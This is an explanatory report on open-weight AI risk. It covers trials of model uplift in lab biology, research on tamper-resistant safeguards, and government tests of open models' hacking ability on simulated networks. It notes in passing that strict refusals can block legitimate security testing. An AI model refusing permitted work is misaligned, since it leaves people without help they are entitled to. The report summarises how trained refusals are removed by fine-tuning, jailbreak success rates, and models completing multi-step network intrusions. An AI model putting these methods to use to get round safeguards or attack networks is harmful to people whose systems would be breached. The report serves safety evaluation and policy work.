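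Four people with models and five without completed all the core tasks. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner on average. They were also more likely to reach each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except one. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that they helped at all.

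That is weak evidence of a modest benefit, and the trial was too small to support a much stronger conclusion about the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people in either group succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An earlier ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found signs that models helped, but the effect was not statistically significant.

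### Why both results can be right

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the increase in accuracy on computer problems, about 3.4 times, is above the top of the pooled laboratory interval. The two studies more likely measured different things. Someone can answer a question correctly after one good exchange with a model, but finishing a laboratory procedure requires getting many steps right in order. Help with the early steps makes little difference if most people fail at a later one.

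A late obstacle can hide earlier progress. Suppose a model raises the share of beginners who reach the last stage from 50% to 60%, and one in ten of those who reach it then succeeds. The completion rate rises only from 5% to 6%. A trial would need roughly 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A much smaller trial that counted only finished work would almost certainly miss the model's effect, even though the model had helped a good deal.

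The internet also compared more favourably with AI models in laboratory work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells shows details that written descriptions leave out. Beginners had trouble recognising bad advice. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think them less helpful, while those without models grew more convinced that models would have helped.

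### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Many readers took the laboratory result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. To check this, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, worked with RAND to review the participants' chat records and notebooks. They focused on the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, a decision that needs no manual skill.

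Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 participants with models had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt. Twelve of them completed the task, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was about 41%. The original analysis had instead counted all 56 participants with models who requested the correct pieces, although many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Under that count the success rate was only 21%, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

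These 29 people may have been more careful or more able than the others, so better advice might not have raised the overall success rate to 41%. Still, the finding considerably weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, at least for this task. Many participants failed because models gave them wrong answers to a problem that a computer can solve, and models are improving quickly at such problems. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and cope better with badly written questions. Nobody has yet published a large trial testing whether beginners finish more of the work with these newer models.

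Forecasters expect only a small improvement. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity specialists, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Before they saw the trial's results, their median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish without models and 27% with them. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. After learning the real figures, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with models would finish if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis, which gives some reason to expect a larger rise.

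Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once forecasters knew the trial's results, but rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. So these forecasters treat laboratory skill as one obstacle among several, and a fivefold increase in beginners' success would only about double their initial estimate. These are opinions about rare events, however, and individual estimates varied enormously.

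The timing of such trials is a particular problem for open weights. One of the trial's senior researchers drew lessons from it in a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Preparing the trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies launched four leading models while it was running. The post proposes running a large trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers use before each release. If a trial finds a danger, the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards. METR notes that the plan does not work for releases that nobody can reverse, which include every release of open weights.

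### What about experts?

There are more beginners than trained biologists, but a trained biologist needs much less help to become dangerous. An expert can ask precise questions, notice a wrong answer and carry out a procedure without first learning to use the equipment. OpenAI's 2024 study tentatively supports this, as the estimated benefit of GPT-4 was larger for experts than for students.

Anthropic has since reported larger effects in written exercises. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on its tests of the model, biologists with doctorates who used the model did 1.97 times as well at planning the reconstruction of a virus as similar people with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, experts with the model earned 64% of the available marks and those without it earned 37%, a statistically significant difference. Graders found flaws in even the best plans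 and judged none of them fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own models on small groups, and nobody had to carry out a plan.

For SecureBio's review of GPT-5.5, three biologists spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of the model. When one of them described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished study. It usually withheld practical details when a request looked dangerous. The reviewers thought this would reduce its usefulness for beginners more than for experienced people, who can do a lot with a good research direction alone.

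No published randomised trial has yet tested experts using models in the laboratory. METR explains that expert teams are hard to recruit and that success is hard to define when the work is new. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because experts are the people most likely to turn a model's advice into a working weapon, and researchers have studied them least.

### Where open-weight models stand

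Almost all these results come from closed models, and there is little public evidence on open-weight models in biology. In one of the most direct studies, from August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. The modified model still did worse than o3 and was at most slightly better than other companies' open models. This was reassuring about the release of gpt-oss at the time, but less reassuring about open models as a group, since o3 had already beaten most virologists on SecureBio's test.

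The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested more recent open models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, with general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9%) and below GPT-5.5 (95.5%). Most leading models now score above 90% on those questions, so the questions don't distinguish well between them.

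CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, although it refused more often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its results measure the model's willingness to help without showing how useful the help would be. That willingness matters little once someone can train the refusals away. The official assessment of Kimi K3 concentrated on hacking, where CAISI found that it outperformed GLM-5.2.

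Without direct biology scores for open-weight models, the best estimate comes from their general ability. GPT-5.2 is newer than every model in the laboratory trial, so an open-weight model that matches it overall is probably at least as good at biology as the models those participants used. Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger still. If open models trail in biology by about as much as they do elsewhere, some may already match GPT-5.5's April 2026 virology score. But they could trail by more in biology, particularly if developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. Running SecureBio's tests on each major open model, before and after removing its refusals, would resolve much of this uncertainty and cost little compared with a laboratory trial.

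### Specialised biological models

Biologists also use AI models that learn from protein structures or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. These models can predict a protein's shape or propose new proteins with a desired function. Many come from universities, where publishing code and weights lets others check and extend the work. NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives the example of RFdiffusion3, a protein-design model that the University of Washington released as open-source software in December 2025. It is about ten times faster than its predecessor and can do tasks that used to require separate models.

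Most of the biological AI tools that cause the greatest concern are already open. Bengio and colleagues cite research that judged 23% of the highest-performing biological tools to have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In a separate survey of 375 tools, only 3% had any safeguards. A rule that covered only language models would leave all these tools available.

Language models may let more people do what trained biologists already can, while biological design models may let trained biologists make things that nobody could make before. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points to scientists' recent use of AI to produce novel viruses and argues that governments should build layered defences before such abilities advance further. Someone still has to make and test the designs, many of which will fail, and beginners lack the laboratory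 skill to do this.

Until recently, these tools also required programming skill and knowledge of which tool to use, but language models can increasingly supply both. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software) could help experts test far more designs and help people remove the safeguards that some biological models have. In SecureBio's protein-design exercise, GPT-5.5 understood the available tools well and could work with them, but it refused so many tasks that its overall ability was hard to judge. Someone who had modified an open-weight model would not face those refusals. The risk from a new open language model therefore includes what it allows people to do with biological tools that are already public, which a test of the language model alone would miss.

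## Can safeguards survive once the weights are public?

People who download a model can leave out its filters and run it where nobody can monitor them, so only the safeguards in the weights remain. Most of these are trained refusals, which are easy to remove. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, at least for some biological knowledge. It looks less promising for hacking, because so much of the skill comes from ordinary programming.

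### Why trained refusals are shallow

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict trillions of words of text. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests in a much shorter stage near the end of training, which changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge largely intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little more training can bring those abilities back.

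Removing refusals is far easier than building a capable model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, describes refusal training as often easy for anyone with the weights to reverse. When OpenAI tried removing refusals from its own gpt-oss, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

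Researchers have tried to build more tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning ones that better survive later changes to the weights. They often measure this resistance in training steps, each of which slightly adjusts the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Inventors of these safeguards often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples or more. But Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the methods, even the best lasted only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

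With enough data and further training, people can undo any safeguard, so Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. Even thousands of training steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable data could be harder, but it is unclear how much that would slow an attacker.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it by training private copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls this method malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not have built a similar model from scratch. Before this, developers of open models had usually reported how often the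 released version refused unsafe requests.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Specialist biology questions, with web browsing | 264 hacking-competition challenges, with a command line and web browsing |
| Tests | Eight sets of questions, four of them from SecureBio | Harder competition challenges and five cyber ranges (simulated networks) |
| Effect of the training | Large on several tests, partly because refusals stopped | Slight, and within the margin of error |
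| Comparison with o3 | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and similar on average on SecureBio's | Never better |
| Comparison with other open models | Slightly ahead overall | None made |

On a test covering the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero only because it refused to answer. The altered copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task.

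The original model had never refused the hacking test tasks, so removing its refusals did not improve its results. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. No model, including o3, succeeded on the cyber ranges without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could tolerate that many failures when searching downloaded code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live network.

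OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase open models' capabilities in biology but would not advance them substantially. The company had also judged that o3 fell below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The biology comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI did not give rival open models the same extra training and so probably underestimated them. But OpenAI may also have underestimated gpt-oss, since it used fairly simple tools and did not try adding back the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

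The evidence on hacking was thinner, because OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. CAISI later published scores for several open models on two hacking tests. On both, gpt-oss scored higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open model that was already public when gpt-oss came out. The scores were 49.5 to 35.5 on Cybench, a set of competition challenges, and 42.2 to 36.0 on CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications. The hacking ability of gpt-oss was still limited in absolute terms.

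OpenAI's conclusion also depended on the models available in August 2025. In July 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released that February. On Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the closed models of about 1 September 2026, more than a year after o3. The same comparison today could therefore favour releasing a far more capable model. OpenAI advised considering absolute risk as well, and warned that even small open models might eventually reach its "High" level.

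The method remains useful because it tests the model an attacker could make rather than the one the developer releases. Yet as of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can filter dangerous material out of training data so that an attacker would have to teach it to the model from the beginning. To test this approach, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the data and others on versions without documents related to dangerous biology.

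The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with the subject. The strict version removed every flagged document, which cut 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of a smaller collection used at the end of training. A gentler version passed the flagged documents in the smaller collection to a second program, which restored the harmless ones and reduced the loss there to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training required.

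The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge. The filtered models did badly on these but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards the researchers added after training lasted.

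This is the strongest published evidence that a safeguard can last in an open-weight language model, but the barrier is still low for a well-resourced attacker, since 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the original training data. The models were also small, with about 1/400 of Kimi K3's parameters, and had not been trained to hold conversations or use tools. Larger models may learn more from each example, so a few missed documents could matter more.

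OpenAI got a much weaker result from filtering gpt-oss's training data. It removed some hazardous text and cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI had not cut the biology data this way for o4-mini, a similar model, yet the two performed about equally well on biology tests once OpenAI had trained away their refusals. The most likely explanation is that half the material was still enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues think the details of filtering matter a great deal, and note that developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them.

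Even a thorough filter cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when the relevant text was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this problem. But none of their defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

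Attackers would probably use such documents, since OpenAI gave gpt-oss web browsing because it improves results in biology. Filtering could still make the model worse at searching, because people who know a field are better at finding and judging sources. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large language models.

### Why filtering worked less well for genetic models

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval to measure how well this precaution worked.

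The safeguard failed quickly in some cases. After less than an hour of further training on close relatives of an unfamiliar virus, using a single high-end chip, Evo 2 could model that virus about as well as the harmless DNA in its original training data. Training on more distant relatives helped much less. In one virus family, longer training only partly restored performance, and in another it made no significant difference.

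Evo 2 also held information about viruses that its developers had tried to exclude. The researchers measured how well its predictions about the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be a perfect match. Further training raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained without such a filter. But the researchers got 0.159 from Evo 2's internal representations without retraining it. It had presumably learned patterns from other organisms that also apply to viruses.

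That may be why this filter was much weaker than the one for text. A fact about a dangerous virus often appears in a limited number of documents, while related genetic patterns recur across many forms of life. But the recovered ability was modest, and Wei and colleagues say people could not readily exploit it to cause harm. They tested only one model, and their data on viral lethality covered only influenza A in mice.

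### Can developers remove hacking skill?

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so that publishing the weights would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

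The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took away less than 10 points of a 57-point improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Anyone who wanted the missing ability could also use another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% according to Moonshot. These figures describe the models as released, so Moonshot would have to attack its own safeguard, as OpenAI did, to show how much of the lost skill further training could restore.

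The removal does not seem to have harmed ordinary programming much. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Kimi's high hacking score suggests that much of its hacking skill comes from general training in writing code and using tools. To exploit a flaw, a model must understand what a program does, run it, notice unexpected behaviour and try again, which is also how programmers find and fix bugs. The gpt-oss study supports this explanation, because specialised practice helped little while the model's general abilities were weak.

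Kimi K3 is the best evidence that a model can have strong general abilities but be weak at advanced hacking. It did well on general tests, but TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that it failed to run code of its choosing in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 tasks on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and those outputs would have contained few examples of advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests.

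If that explanation is right, a shortage of hacking examples can hold back a model's most advanced hacking skills even as its programming improves. But practice can make up for the shortage. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone with enough expertise and computing power could give similar practice to a model whose developer had left it out. Removing hacking material may therefore delay capable attackers, and do more to limit people who use the model without modifying it.

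The prospects are better for biology in text models. Much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specialised facts that most users never need, while anyone who wants help with programming needs a model that understands how programs fail. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out a whole area of science can have a lasting effect, whereas filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. Legitimate virologists and vaccine researchers would find the filtered model less useful and might need a separate closed model with access controls.

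### What released models refuse

Refusals still affect people who lack the skill or patience to find or make a modified copy. But some leading open models rarely refuse harmful requests even without modification. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test.

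CAISI found a more mixed pattern in GLM-5.2, which refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it refused none of ten longer tasks that required it to develop working exploits. GLM-5.2 seems to respond more to a stated malicious intent, which an attacker can leave out, than to the work itself.

CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, as a private user could, but left the trained refusals in place, so a determined person could expect at least as much help as its results show. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of recent open models. In government tests described by TechInformed, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

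Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but the government results on other open models are consistent with it.

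Strict refusals can also block legitimate work, since a model that will not complete a safety organisation's hacking test may also refuse to help a company test its own network. Closed models are not reliably protected either. The Next Web reported that Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, xAI and Google can still patch their models.

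### Unsolved technical problems

Modular training could keep a model useful to specialists without making its dangerous knowledge public. A developer would train the network so that this knowledge was confined to one removable part, then give vetted users the whole model and publish the rest. This would work only if the separation were clean, because any dangerous knowledge that leaked into the rest of the network would be published too. The published part would also have the same weaknesses as a model trained on filtered data, since people could supply the missing information or train it back in.

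Developers can also publish most of a model and keep some of its layers on their own servers. Casper and colleagues explain that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that nobody yet knows how much harder this becomes with larger ones. Constantly exchanging data with those servers also slows the model down. Encryption could in principle let people hold a model they cannot run without the developer, but current methods are practical only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. With both methods, users lose some of the independence that makes open weights attractive, so Casper and colleagues treat them as possible steps before a full release.

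Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures, so that the models would give bad advice if someone removed their refusals. O'Brien and colleagues had difficulty making this work on a large scale. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may not be enough, because a model might work out dangerous facts from the harmless documents that remain. Filters also have to work in many languages and on images as well as text.

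Developers also lack a standard way to test whether any of these defences works. Most research on tamper resistance considers only fine-tuning, but people can also alter a model by, for example, merging it with another model or deleting some of its connections. A defence that withstands one change may fail against another, and there are too many combinations to test them all. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in an evaluation but give little protection afterwards.

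## How far behind are open-weight models in hacking ability?

In late 2026, the best open-weight models hack about as well as the best closed models did roughly four to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch AI reached similar figures with different tests. The gap varies widely by skill, with open models matching the best closed models on some tests and falling far behind on others. Both kinds are improving quickly, so a gap of the same length now separates much more dangerous models than it did a year ago.

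### Two ways to test hacking

Evaluators test hacking ability with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. A narrow task gives the model one problem, such as breaking a weak cipher or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. In many of these tasks, the model proves it has broken in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. On a cyber range, the model gets a simulated company network and a goal, and has to find its own way from machine to machine.

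Evaluators measure the capability gap by finding the earliest closed model that scored about as high as the open one, then counting the months between the two releases. The result depends partly on the dates they use. On Raschka's measure of general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights and 93 days behind a month later, because the lag grows every day until a better open model comes out. Evaluators also have to decide whether to count closed models released only to selected customers, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which set records for hacking in April 2026.

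Narrow tasks and ranges can show different gaps because an attack on a network is a chain of steps. If an attack has 32 steps and a model cannot retry any of them, a model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will complete about 52% of attacks. At 95% per step it will complete 19%, and at 90% only 3%. Models with these three success rates would look similar on a set of separate tasks. Real models can retry, so they do better than this, but ranges still magnify small differences in reliability. Ranges also require a model to keep track of a plan for many hours, which even a model that is good at hacking can do badly.

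### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI's first public estimate of the gap compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. For the narrow part, AISI used 70 tasks that covered finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, analysing programs and breaking encryption. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need:

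| Grade | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

GLM-5.2 did about as well in all four grades as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had left out 26 of its 96 tasks to compare the results with those of older models. When it ran all 96 with a much larger budget of 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

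The range test used The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The 32-step attack starts from a foothold inside the network and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro's gap on the range was longer than seven months, so the upper end of AISI's "4 to 7 months" reflects GLM-5.2's gap.

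AISI treated the range result as weaker evidence because it had far fewer ranges than tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it was bad at long projects. The cause matters for predicting the gap, since a developer could fix poor planning with general training unrelated to security.

In unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. The gap has probably narrowed since then, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models, so the timing of a few releases could explain some of the change. The four-month figure has better support, because CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6 in its own tests, and The Next Web reports that the non-profit SaferAI put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

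The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. For the price of one run on the range with Opus 4.5, someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro failed partly by chance, but not if it could never get past a particular step. AISI ran the open models through other companies' servers, so its real costs may have differed from these figures, and so would those of an attacker who rented hardware.

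AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it had not adjusted its tools or prompts to improve their performance. It also warned that the results did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models made in April.

### The jumps of spring 2026

Before April 2026, no model had completed the cyber range The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview then completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reported that the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs.

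Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If open-weight models had continued on their own earlier trend, these jumps would have left them much further behind.

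### How open models followed

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and AISI and CAISI tested it together. The table shows its results alongside those of the models that came before and after it.

| Open-weight model (2026) | Result | Closed models on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | The Last Ones: step 11 on average | Leading US models: step 28.5 |
| | ExploitBench: 24.4% | Leading US models: 76.2% |
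| Kimi K3 (July) | The Last Ones: step 17 on average, one full attack in ten | Leading US models: step 28.5; the best two completed six and seven in ten |
| | ExploitBench: 32.2% | Leading US models: 76.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | ExploitBench: 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 76.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October, weights in November) | Doing Life: three full attacks in ten | Claude Mythos 5: two in ten |

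Counting from the first success understates how far behind a model is if it succeeds only occasionally. Kimi K3's one complete attack came less than four months after Mythos Preview's first, but on average Kimi K3 got only about halfway through, while the leading closed models got most of the way. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it initial access.

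Kimi K3 did worse on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a description of each flaw and earns credit for every stage it reaches, from crashing the program, through reading and changing its memory, to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage on any of the 41 flaws, so its 32.2% score came entirely from earlier stages. The two institutes based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, because the way they had to host the model limited what else they could run. They described the whole assessment as preliminary.

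GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made it only by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. The company rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its score for exploiting them more than doubled, which the company had not intended. This suggests a developer can close much of the gap in exploitation without training a new model from scratch, which makes the gap hard to forecast from the size or cost of open models.

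Outside evidence also suggests that GLM-5.3 is good at writing exploits. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model used published Firefox fixes to build attacks that worked against six releases of the browser and cost roughly $1,000 each. The fixes showed where the flaws were, so this was easier than finding new ones. But the target was a current browser with more than 200 million users, by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's count in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The result is much more worrying than anything Kimi K3 achieved in July.

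### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, Anthropic's June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the easiest range, Doing Life, as a small corporate network with live antivirus on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. Both models used the same hacking tools and had no internet access. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it.

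Kimi K3.1 Pro completed Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither model broke into the third range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach this level.

Ten attempts each are too few for a precise comparison. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%, so either model could be considerably better than the other. The similar results on all three cyber ranges make a very large difference less likely. Kimi might also do better after fine-tuning, especially since Moonshot had removed some attack material from its training.

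Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so on this evidence the gap was just under five months. But the gap would be longer if an earlier closed model could have done as well. Epoch AI noted that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which selected organisations had been using since 7 April. If Mythos Preview had also completed two or three attacks in ten on Doing Life, the gap would be almost seven months.

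A successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). If this figure leaves out failed attempts, and those cost about the same, an attacker would spend about $140 for each network they broke into. Either amount is far less than a skilled human attacker's time would cost.

### The closed frontier in December

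Mythos 5 was at the frontier in June, but closed models were well ahead of it by the time AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro. A week before the Kimi results, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run, whereas their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The earlier ranges contained a weak route for the models to find, but this one had no deliberate way in and followed many recommended security practices. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

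| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed and tested theories about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. But the test was easier than a real attack in some ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that an error in the setup gave the model a head start.

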